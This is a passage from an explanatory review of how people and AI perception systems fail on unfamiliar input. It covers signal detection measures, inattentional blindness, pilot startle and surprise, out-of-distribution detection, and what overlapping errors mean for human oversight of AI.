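# How people and AI fail on novel input, and what overlapping errors mean for human oversight

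## What counts as novel, and how is a failure to recognise it measured?

Novel input is a case unlike those an observer has learned from or expects. The observer may be a person or a learned perception system, which is a model trained on examples to recognise what is in images or other sensor data. Both sometimes misread novel input. Companies and regulators often put a person in charge of such a system, assuming the person will notice when it goes wrong. That works only if the person does reasonably well on the cases where the system fails. Psychologists, machine-learning researchers and engineers have each studied parts of this problem using terms that do not match well, so the terms need careful definition.

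In a hypothetical case, a lorry trailer lies on its side across a motorway lane at dusk, its pale roof facing the traffic. A car's camera system and its driver both have the trailer in view, and either could fail in three ways. They could misidentify it, as when the system outputs "road sign" or the driver takes it for a bank of mist. They could identify it correctly but too late to brake. Or they could miss it entirely, so that the system reports no object or the driver looks at it without noticing it. All three failures can end in the same crash, but a measure that captures one can overlook another.

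### Novel to whom?

Nothing about the trailer itself settles whether it is novel. A breakdown-truck driver may have seen dozens on their sides and a commuter none. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, turn this into a definition. They take the record E of every state of the world that an agent has experienced, choose a function D for how dissimilar two states are, and call a new state w′ novel if even its closest match in the record is too far away:

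min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w in E

Here δ is the largest difference that still counts as "the same". The record covers what the agent has experienced, whether or not it remembers it. D depends on the task. For example, a red trailer and a blue one are the same to a braking system but may not be to a program that reads company logos.

Boult and colleagues then separate novelty in the world, in what the sensors deliver, and in what the agent registers. They call novelty "imperceptible" if it leaves no unusual trace in the sensor data, and "ignored" if the agent classifies it as something familiar. Ignoring novelty does not always harm performance. In their simulation of a cart balancing a pole, a fixed controller performed as well as before after moderate changes to gravity or to the pole's length, but worse when a sideways force acted on the cart. Likewise, a camera system that labels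 the overturned trailer "parked van" and brakes avoids the crash despite missing the novelty.

A machine's experience is mostly its training data. Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs statistically from that data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division into two kinds. In a covariate shift, the appearance changes but the correct label stays the same, as when a model trained on upright trailers is shown one on its side. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model never learned, so none of the labels it can give is correct.

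This is harder to apply to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They too "remain fundamentally bounded by their training data", in the words of *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), but they have no single training set to compare an input with. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers train these models in stages on different data, so an input can be familiar from one stage and OOD for another. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format, which may resemble the general text used in the first stage but none of the instructions and answers used later. Developers also often keep the data private, so outsiders cannot check what was novel to the model.

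What is novel to a person depends on their past experience, which nobody can list in full, and on what they currently expect. A driver may know what an overturned trailer looks like and still not expect one round the next bend. Experimenters can avoid having to list people's experience by showing them things that are odd to nearly everyone. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered everyday objects at strange angles and asked people and models to pick the right name from two. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of five image-recognition networks scored 70.1%, although Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, reached 97.7%. The researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated images because another network failed on them, which biases the comparison. On the rest,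 people were still nearly perfect and the best of the five networks scored 82%. When people saw the image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on the rotated objects fell towards that of the image-recognition networks. People with the same experience can therefore recognise the same kind of object or fail to, depending on how long they see it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether an observer can spot something rare. On a road that is clear 999 times in 1,000, an observer who always says "clear" is 99.9% accurate but misses every obstacle. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use for such tasks, separates misses, where the observer fails to report something that is there, from false alarms, where the observer reports something that isn't.

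| | Observer says "obstacle" | Observer says "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| There is an obstacle | Hit | Miss |
| The lane is clear | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of obstacle scenes that the observer calls "obstacle". The false-alarm rate F is the share of clear scenes that get the same answer. The theory assumes that each scene gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies from scene to scene and is stronger on average when an obstacle is there, and that the observer says "obstacle" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Two numbers then describe the observer:

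d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the observer tells the two kinds of scene apart. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes. A positive c means reluctance and a negative one readiness. (These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally in both kinds of scene.)

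Suppose a driver watches 100 clips with an obstacle and 100 without, and says "obstacle" on 80 of the first and 10 of the second. Since z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28, d′ = 2.12 and c = 0.22. Another driver has 90 hits and 20 false alarms on the same clips, which gives the same d′ but a c of −0.22. The two drivers distinguish the clips equally well (same d′), but the second says "obstacle" more readily (lower c), and so has more hits and more false alarms.

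Before applying the table to the trailer, the experimenter must decide what to ask and whether to set a deadline. An observer who calls the trailer a parked van scores a hit if the question is "is something in the lane?" but makes an error if it is "what is it?" A late answer counts as a miss only if there is a deadline. Genuinely novel cases are also scarce, and small samples can make the calculation fail. An observer who catches five out of five has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a work on testing how well people use AI, describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the count of hits and one to the number of cases, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92.

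Machine-learning researchers also use hits and false alarms to test whether software can flag OOD input. The software gives each input a score and flags those past a threshold. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUROC) is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for random guessing. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A common detection method, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images, scored 0.537. Training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat. Methods that rely on the model's uncertainty have a related weakness. A model can be confident about an object that was not in its training data, as it might be when it labels the trailer a "road sign", and it can be unsure about an ambiguous picture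 of a familiar object.

### Judging the machine instead of the road

A supervisor has a different signal to detect, which is an error by the machine. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They propose using signal detection theory to study what makes people better or worse at this. A hit is a wrong output that the supervisor rejects, and a miss is one that the supervisor accepts. A false alarm becomes a false override if the supervisor acts on it and replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

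In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary hospital tool, DocBot, which diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and is overseen by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If there are 1,000 cases with two possible diagnoses each, and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, a doctor who overrides DocBot at every disagreement corrects 80 of its 100 errors but changes 180 of its 900 correct answers to wrong ones. This doctor detects errors fairly well (H = 0.80, F = 0.20, d′ = 1.68), but the overrides lower the hospital's accuracy from 90% to 80%.

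The trouble is the criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard rule for where to put it. The checker should intervene when the evidence is at least β* times likelier if the output is wrong than if it is right, with

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

With equal stakes on both sides, DocBot's record gives β* = 9. For a doctor with a d′ of 1.68, that means a criterion of about 1.3, at which the doctor corrects about 32 errors, wrongly overrides 14 correct answers and raises accuracy to nearly 92%. If a missed error matters nine times as much as a false override, β* falls to 1 and the doctor is right to override at every disagreement. If the machine is wrong half the time on novel input, equal stakes also give β* = 1, so a good supervisor should intervene much more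 readily there. To do that, the supervisor must recognise that the input is novel.

Real supervisors can do much worse than the imaginary doctor. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions, deepfakes and news headlines with advice from an AI. When people initially disagreed with the AI and it was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Berger and colleagues call accepting correct advice a "hit", the reverse of the labelling above, which changes the sign of c but not d′. If the task is treated as detecting the AI's errors, the pooled rates are H = 0.80 and F = 0.66, which give a d′ of only 0.43 and a c of −0.63. Having disagreed with the AI, these people could barely tell whether it was right, and they were strongly biased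 towards deciding it was wrong.

An overseer who detects an error must also be able to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as signal detection and treats intervention as a further step, which requires authority, skill and an action that is still available. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and situation), self-control and fitting intentions. A driver who recognises the trailer but has no room to stop has epistemic access but lacks causal power.

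*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) offers two possible standards for success. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person unaided. DocBot's doctor, who overrides the AI whenever they disagree, fails the first standard and just meets the second.

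### Three supervisory jobs

The word "supervisor" covers jobs with quite different demands. One is checking a finished answer, as when a radiologist reviews a scan that software has already marked. The radiologist has the case on screen, must give a verdict, and usually has some time to reach it. The measures above apply directly to this job.

A person standing by to take over from an automated system has a different task from someone who is given cases to judge. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe what engineers call supervisory control as setting high-level goals, monitoring the system and intervening only if necessary. The driver of a partly automated car does this, and has to notice when a situation needs a judgement and make it in time to be of use. Douer and Meyer add that designers often keep people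 in the loop to deal with unexpected events which those people may be unable to handle.

A person may also review only the cases that the machine refers to them. Wang and colleagues list escalation to a human among the possible responses once a system has diagnosed its input as unfamiliar. The person then sees only the inputs that the machine detects as unfamiliar. If the camera system classifies the trailer as a road sign, it doesn't refer the case, and the person may have an excellent record on every case they receive without ever learning about the trailer.

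### Where the errors fall

Supervision depends on whether the person and the AI err on the same cases, as well as on how often each errs. Each case has four possible outcomes. The percentages below come from Berger and colleagues' pooled data and compare the AI's judgements with those people made without its advice. The figures for the two cells where both gave the same verdict are calculated by subtraction from the AI's overall accuracy of 77%, so all four percentages are approximate.

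| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Both right: 56% | Only the machine right: 21% |
| Machine wrong | Only the person right: 13% | Both wrong: 10% |

Error correlation (φ) is how far the two observers' errors fall on the same cases. It is zero when they overlap no more than chance would produce, positive when they overlap more and negative when they overlap less. In this table the machine is wrong on 23% of cases and the person on 31%. Unrelated errors would coincide on about 7% of cases, and the actual figure is 10%, a mild positive correlation. Pooling ten tasks of unequal difficulty could account for some of that. Errors are complementary when they fall largely on different cases, so that each observer could correct many of the other's. (Error consistency, a related measure common in vision research, also takes in the cases that both get right.)

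The bottom row gives the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors on which the person is right. It is 13 out of 23, or about 57%. The same people were right on 69% of all cases, so their overall accuracy overstates how well they catch this machine's errors.

The table doesn't show whether two wrong observers gave the same wrong answer. If only two answers are possible, they must have given the same one, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Wrong answers can differ when there are many possibilities, as when a camera system labels the trailer "road sign" and a driver sees mist. Comparing those answers would still show that something needs a second look.

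## How do people fail when they meet something unexpected?

A driver might overlook the overturned trailer, mistake it for mist, or see a pale shape and dismiss it because pale shapes at dusk are hardly ever trailers. Or the driver might recognise the trailer at once and swerve into the next lane without looking. If we score only whether the driver detected something solid blocking the lane, the first three failures count as misses and the last counts as a hit. But all four have different causes and are likely under different conditions.

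### Not noticing

People focused on one task often miss unexpected things in plain view. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and experience does not prevent it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. Each radiologist searched five scans, each with 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 did not report it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of why radiologists make mistakes, reports that they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images containing the gorilla. Twelve of the 20 had looked directly at it, so tracking their gaze would not have revealed that they missed it.

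The experiment showed each radiologist only one gorilla, so it gives a miss rate but no false-alarm rate, and neither d′ nor a criterion can be calculated. Finding gorillas is also not part of a radiologist's job, and this one was dark while the nodules were bright. People may do better when the unexpected thing matters to their task, but not reliably. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which Pammer and colleagues showed people road scenes, taken from inside a car, for 1.5 seconds each and asked whether the road looked safe. When a child was running towards the road, 10% of people did not report the child. More than half did not see an adult or a child standing close to the road. These people were looking for hazards, though they had little time.

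*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review, found five papers on the subject. Some of the unexpected objects shown to radiologists in these papers would have mattered to a patient, such as a large breast mass. The review also cites evidence that noticing one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice others in the same image.

### Dismissing what is rare

Nobody had told the radiologists to look for gorillas, but people who screen for cancers or weapons know what they are looking for and rarely encounter it. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, while the usual laboratory search task has a target in half of the displays. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from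 7% to 30%. Researchers have since found the same effect with road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

The evidence strongly suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), rather than because they see them less well (lower sensitivity, or d′). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between low (1–30%) and medium (40–60%) rates of targets. People's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while their d′ differed by only 0.13, which is compatible with no difference. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true shift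 may be somewhat smaller. Individual experiments sometimes find a drop in sensitivity. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports one, but it was tiny compared with the change in criterion.

This shift is not obviously a mistake. Under the rule for β* given earlier, an observer who only wants to be right as often as possible should become more reluctant to report a target as targets become rarer. Suppose someone misses 7% of targets when half the displays contain one, and also raises a false alarm on 7% of the empty displays, which gives a d′ of 2.95. If only 1% of displays contain a target and both mistakes are equally bad, β* is 99, and the most accurate policy misses about 53% of the targets. Missing 30% would suit someone who considered a miss about six times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting seems more than high enough for letters on a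 laboratory screen, but it is much too low for a tumour or a bomb, where the shift does harm.

The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to undo. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues made to the task, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people detect more of the rare ones. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect from a remedy that shifts the criterion without changing d′.

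Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because being told repeatedly that they were right to report nothing confirmed that targets were rare. Without feedback the shift was smaller, and in some experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, it disappeared. In related tasks where people sort items into categories, the shift can even reverse, so that people count more and more things as members of the rare category. Screeners often learn the right answer late or never, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the problem they face. A good machine's errors are also rare targets, so people who check its work are probably under the same pressure, but how strong that pressure is may depend on how often they learn the right answer.

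Researchers disagree about how much of this is dismissal. Wolfe's account has two thresholds, one for how much evidence an item needs and another for how long a person searches before giving up. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024), a study of moving displays, rejects early quitting as the explanation there. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, many of these misses count as not noticing rather than dismissal, because the person never weighs the evidence. But someone who answers "absent" without really looking should also lose sensitivity, and the pooled studies show no reliable loss, so mind wandering is unlikely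 to fully explain the misses.

### Startle, surprise and the wrong explanation

Much of the research on what happens after a person does notice something unexpected comes from aviation. Researchers distinguish startle, a fast, involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, from surprise, a slower response to an event that does not fit what the person expected. A loud bang can startle people who know it is coming, and a landing-gear light that fails to come on can surprise a pilot without startling them. Surprise seems to be much more common. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (2023) cites a count of American incident reports from 1994 to 2013 in which 902 involved surprise and 134 involved startle.

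Startle begins as a reflex. According to the same review, the facial muscles first move about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus. Within roughly 100 milliseconds the person blinks, grimaces, raises the shoulders and bends the elbows. The amygdala, a part of the brain which quickly and roughly assesses threat, triggers this through the brainstem long before the cortex has worked out what happened, which takes around 500 milliseconds. If the cortex finds no danger, the reaction fades. If the threat persists, a general stress response builds up, in which adrenaline and cortisol enter the blood and heart rate, blood pressure and breathing all rise. The review gives estimates of how long startle interferes with different tasks: about 3 seconds for simple movements, up to 10 for complex ones and 30 to 60 for processing information, although the longest figures rest mainly on experiments from around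 1970.

Surprise takes longer because the person has to find a new explanation. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of both reactions based on frames. A frame is a structure of knowledge, learned from experience, that links what a person perceives to an explanation, expectations and suitable actions. The person interprets what they perceive through the active frame, acts, and perceives the result. Results that fit the frame strengthen it. A mismatch produces surprise only if it is large enough to cross a threshold, so faint signs of something unlikely can cause no surprise.

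A surprised person can try to make sense of the mismatch in three ways. Suppose a driver believes the road ahead is clear apart from some mist, then sees an odd shape. The driver might keep this frame and decide the shape was a trick of the light, add to the frame by deciding there is a sign behind the mist, or abandon it and conclude that something is blocking the lane. Landman and colleagues call this last response reframing and place a further threshold before it, because people tend to avoid so complete a change of mind. Reframing takes effort, and stress makes it harder because a stressed person attends to whatever is most striking, struggles to connect pieces of information and prefers familiar solutions. Startle can therefore make surprise worse by adding stress, but a person can also fail to reframe without being startled.

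*Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the model, applies it to several accidents and incidents. One is Air France 447, which lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft went into an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilots did not recognize the stall, even though the aircraft shook and the stall warning sounded. They had little training in stalls at high altitude, and may have believed that they were flying too fast, a danger they knew well. Strong control movements just after the autopilot disconnected suggest that the pilot flying was also startled.

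Other crews made mistakes with little sign of being startled. In 2005 the captain of West Caribbean Airways 708 apparently mistook a stall for an engine failure and raised the nose, which makes a stall worse. The first officer correctly called out the stall twice, but the captain disregarded him. Near Brisbane in 2013, the crew of a Boeing 737 corrected an unwanted climb caused by an autopilot setting. When the aircraft later began to bank to the left, they blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise it was off.

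These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because the model puts no number on either threshold and, with hindsight, one can find a mistaken frame behind almost any accident. Landman's experiments on bank angle, in a simulator and in a real aircraft, are better evidence. The experimenters misled participants about which way the aircraft was tilting and then asked them to level the wings. Expectation alone made some participants misread the instrument that shows the horizon, though it was working, and steer the wrong way. They steered too quickly for the error to come from being overwhelmed.

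### Responding badly

Incident reports suggest that startle and surprise are also associated with poor aircraft handling. *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* describes a keyword search of 38,655 reports to NASA's incident database, of which 6.8% mentioned startle or surprise. Loss of control was 2.4 times as common in those reports as in the rest. But losing control is itself startling, so the figure cannot show whether the loss of control came before or after the startle or surprise.

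Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tried to separate the two. They briefed 20 airline pilots on how to recover from a stall and let them practise in a simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once anticipated and once as a surprise, and half of them had the surprise first. In the anticipated version, the pilots knew that the stall would come when they crossed a landmark. In the surprise version, the researchers had convinced them that a different part of the experiment, on illusions of movement, had begun. Just as the stall started, the researchers also asked them for a rating on a motion-sickness scale placed low beside the throttles, so that they were looking away from their displays. The table shows the number of pilots, out of 20, who met each of four criteria based on the official recovery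 procedure.

| Criterion | Stall anticipated | Stall a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Responded promptly to stall warnings and avoided new ones | 10 | 5 |
| Used the pitch trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Of the 20 pilots, 14 met fewer criteria when the stall surprised them, six met the same number and none met more. The pilots took an average of 4.12 seconds to first respond to the surprise stall, compared with 2.02 seconds when they expected it, though some of that delay may be the time they took to look back at the displays. Their average rating of their surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, and of startle from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, which was not statistically significant, and heart rate increased by about 14 beats a minute whether or not they expected the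 stall. The pilots therefore followed the procedure less closely without reporting much more stress, as we would expect if their difficulty was in reframing. Still, all of them recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Several had trouble with the procedure even when they expected the stall, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that fully trained pilots might have coped better with the surprise.

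A more recent experiment seems at first to show the opposite. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight simulated scenarios. Two were a normal take-off and a normal landing. The other six included events such as an engine failure, a lightning strike, a piece of cargo breaking loose or the main flight display going black. While flying, the pilots listened to spoken digits and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. After each scenario, they rated their startle and surprise on questionnaires scored from 1 to 5.

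After adjusting for differences between scenarios and between pilots, pilots responded to the digits 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle. An extra point of surprise was associated with a difference of 2 milliseconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither rating predicted how many digits the pilots got right. The startle effect is fairly small. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 0.2 seconds, whereas the engine failure added 0.26 seconds relative to a normal take-off, regardless of how startled or surprised the pilot was. Lightning was the most startling event on average, but it slowed pilots' responses no more than the normal take-off did.

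The two experiments do not necessarily conflict on whether surprise impairs pilots, because they measured different things. In the stall experiment, pilots had to work out what was happening and choose the right actions, and a wrong frame should interfere with both. In the other, they had to judge whether digits were odd or even, which does not require understanding why the aircraft is rolling. A pilot could keep up with the digits while misunderstanding the emergency, or fall behind on them while handling it well.

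The studies also differ in design. Landman and colleagues tested the same pilots on the same stall and varied whether they expected it. Chen and colleagues used events that differed in many ways and statistically removed the average differences between them. Their analysis therefore tested whether pilots who felt more surprised than others by the same event were also slower. Most pilots rated the abnormal events as quite surprising, so there may have been little variation to compare. Across the eight scenarios, pilots were slower in the more surprising ones (a correlation of 0.72), but several of those also required them to fight the controls, and eight scenarios are very few for a correlation. Pilots also rated their surprise afterwards, and those who struggled may remember being more startled. Alternatively, a third factor, such as lack of practice, may cause both the startle and the slowness.

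The stall experiment is therefore the stronger evidence that an unexpected event disrupts a practised procedure. It is less clear that surprise alone caused the disruption, because the pilots were also more startled and had just been distracted. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that startle may slow people down, but it cannot establish this.

Other experiments have found that startle does little or no harm. In *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*, Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025) gave people a single mental task in a laboratory. Startle did not impair their performance, and they did slightly better when the task was demanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that people compensate easily when they have only one thing to do and feel no real threat. In *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses*, Sehlström, Ljungberg and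 colleagues (2022) found that startling sounds raised the skin's electrical conductance, a sign of arousal, but that people with stronger bodily reactions did not do worse. This does not rule out an effect on everyone, and earlier work by Thackray had found a link between stronger reactions and worse performance. Sehlström and colleagues also suspect that their task was easy enough to leave people with spare capacity.

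Averages may also hide large differences between people. In *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*, Martin, Murray and colleagues (2016) had pilots abandon a landing approach twice, once with a fire alarm and the sound of an explosion and once without. About a third of the pilots showed considerable impairment. An organisation that relies on one supervisor cannot use an average across pilots to determine whether that person would be similarly impaired.

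### What people do well

Most surprises in the cockpit have no serious consequences. The 20 pilots who departed from the stall procedure still recovered, and the Brisbane crew found their mistake after 80 seconds. When the main display went black in Chen and colleagues' simulator, pilots rated the event 3.9 out of 5 for surprise, but their accuracy with the digits fell by only about 2 percentage points, no more than in normal flight. Surprise did little damage here, where pilots could get the same information from the window or a backup display, and the aircraft kept flying normally, so they didn't have to act at once.

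People can also act sensibly without knowing what they are looking at. A driver who cannot identify an object in the road can often judge that it is large, probably solid and not moving, and that braking is right whether it is a trailer, a fallen sign or part of a bridge. In Landman and colleagues' model, perception and action are harder when no frame fits, but still possible. A pilot in that position can return to a simpler autopilot mode, which makes sense under many explanations and leaves time to look for the right one. The pilot experiments did not measure this kind of reasoning directly, but some evidence suggests that it improves with practice. In another of Landman's experiments, ten pilots who had trained on varied, unannounced problems were more likely than ten others to apply their skills in a new situation.

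People mainly need time, as they did to recognise oddly posed objects in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment. Reasoning about an object they cannot name presumably takes longer still. If a driver at 110 km/h were delayed by the same 2.1 seconds as the surprised pilots, the car would travel another 64 metres before the driver reacted.

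## How do learned perception systems fail on unfamiliar input?

A camera system that encounters the overturned trailer labels the scene in a fraction of a second, however strange the scene is, without the two-second delay that surprise can cause. Its mistakes come from how it produces the label.

### From an image to a label

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers giving the colour and brightness of each pixel. The layers of its neural network turn these into features, which are numbers that measure how strongly the image shows patterns learned in training, such as an edge, a wheel or a patch of tarmac. The last layer combines the features into one score for each class the network was trained to recognise. A function called softmax then converts the scores into percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the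 results. The classifier outputs the class with the highest percentage.

Suppose a classifier knows only three classes and gives the trailer these made-up scores:

| Class | Score | e to the power of the score | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign | 3 | 20.09 | 97.6% |
| Parked van | −1 | 0.37 | 1.8% |
| Pedestrian | −2 | 0.14 | 0.7% |

None of the three classes is right, but softmax still divides 100% among them, and here one gets 97.6%. A genuine road sign might score 13, 9 and 8 and get exactly the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. The network can therefore be highly confident in one class while having little evidence for any of them.

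*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a network trained only on the handwritten digits 0 to 5. The network labelled an 8 as a 3, even though the 8's features were closer to those of the 2s in its training data.

Driving systems often classify every point in the scene rather than the whole image, a task called segmentation. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a network using lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) labelling an armchair in the road as "road". That is worse than labelling it a parked van, since a car may brake for a van, but there is no reason to brake for road.

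### Cues that held only in training

Training rewards only features that separate the classes, whether or not a person would use them. This is why the network that Li and colleagues trained on cats barely distinguished them from dogs.

The best-known examples of misleading cues come from older networks. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues showed networks and people pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly went by shape, while the networks mostly went by texture. Other researchers at the time found that networks had trouble recognising cows on beaches, having mostly seen them on grass, and that noise or blur lowered networks' accuracy much more than people's. Larger models trained on much bigger and more varied image collections rely more on shape and handle such changes far better. Gemini 1.5 Flash's near-human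 score on oddly posed objects fits that trend.

Larger networks and more training data have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues tested how much of the information needed to recognise unknown classes a network's features contain. They trained a simple detector on the features of both known and unknown images, an advantage no real system has. Even with the largest network, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the detector's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect on a hard set of unknown classes. Texture can also still mislead networks. Those trained on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, labelled pictures of striped surfaces with about as much confidence as ordinary photographs, presumably because stripes are a good cue to some of the classes they were trained on.

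### No "none of these"

Adding a class for everything else is only a partial remedy for forced choice. Li and colleagues added an "other" class to a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Developers of driving systems cannot collect examples that resemble every future obstacle, so an "other" class will cover only some of them.

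Another approach uses open-vocabulary models, which match parts of an image to text, so a user can add a class such as "debris" or "road hazard" without retraining. In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on real driving video from Waymo, a robotaxi company. They inserted 3D models of about 670 objects that belonged to none of the usual driving classes into the video, then scored each open-vocabulary model from 0 to 100 on how well it found and outlined these objects. Four of the five scored 1 or less. Several discarded the objects because the objects matched no listed class well enough, and another could not locate them from such general words. The fifth scored 30.9, but its score varied a lot with the choice of words.

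General-purpose models that answer in sentences can reply that they do not recognise something, because they do not have to choose from a list. Whether they do so when they should depends on how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

### Confidence that does not fall

Networks are often no less confident about unfamiliar things than about familiar ones. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on known and unknown images and set a confidence cut-off that 95% of the known images passed. On average, more than 60% of the unknown images passed too.

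Low confidence does not reliably indicate unfamiliar input either. When Li and colleagues compared photographs containing several familiar objects with images of unknown classes, confidence separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.6, slightly better than guessing.

Some researchers try to isolate the uncertainty that comes from too little training data, for example by training several networks and checking where they disagree. But this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even for objects that were never in it. In a test with three known classes, Li and colleagues found that more training data made one such method worse at detecting unknown objects.

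### Labels that flip

A car has to track objects over time as well as label them. Software called a tracker links detections in successive video frames into a single object with a history of positions. Another program uses that history to predict where the object will go. An unfamiliar object can disturb this process because several classes may get similar scores, so a small change in angle or light can change which class scores highest. The trailer might be a "road sign" in one frame, a "parked van" in the next, and then a "road sign" again.

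The harm depends on what the software does when an object's label changes. If it treats a relabeled van as a new object, it discards the van's earlier positions and cannot estimate speed from the single position left. It may also apply the wrong assumptions about movement, such as expecting a van labeled as a sign to stay still. The software in an Uber test car made both kinds of error before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

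Mohan and colleagues measured how well trackers followed unknown objects, though they did not count label changes. With views from several cameras, the best combination of segmentation and tracking scored 25.5 out of 100 for linking an unknown object's appearances. When they gave a tracker perfect outlines and classes, the score rose to 61.6, so poor segmentation explains much of the difficulty but not all of it. Familiar objects scored only 43.5 under the same conditions. Many of those were cars and pedestrians, while the inserted unknown objects never moved, so the higher score does not mean that unknown objects are generally easier to follow.

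### Detecting what is unfamiliar

Developers can also add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector without changing the classifier. The detector's score may come from the classifier's confidence or features, or from a second model. In signal detection terms, moving the detector's threshold shifts the criterion, but raising d′ requires a score that better separates familiar from unfamiliar input.

The 14 networks flagged 5% of known images and less than 40% of unknown ones, which gives a d′ below 1.4. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of unknown images would also flag more than 60% of known ones.

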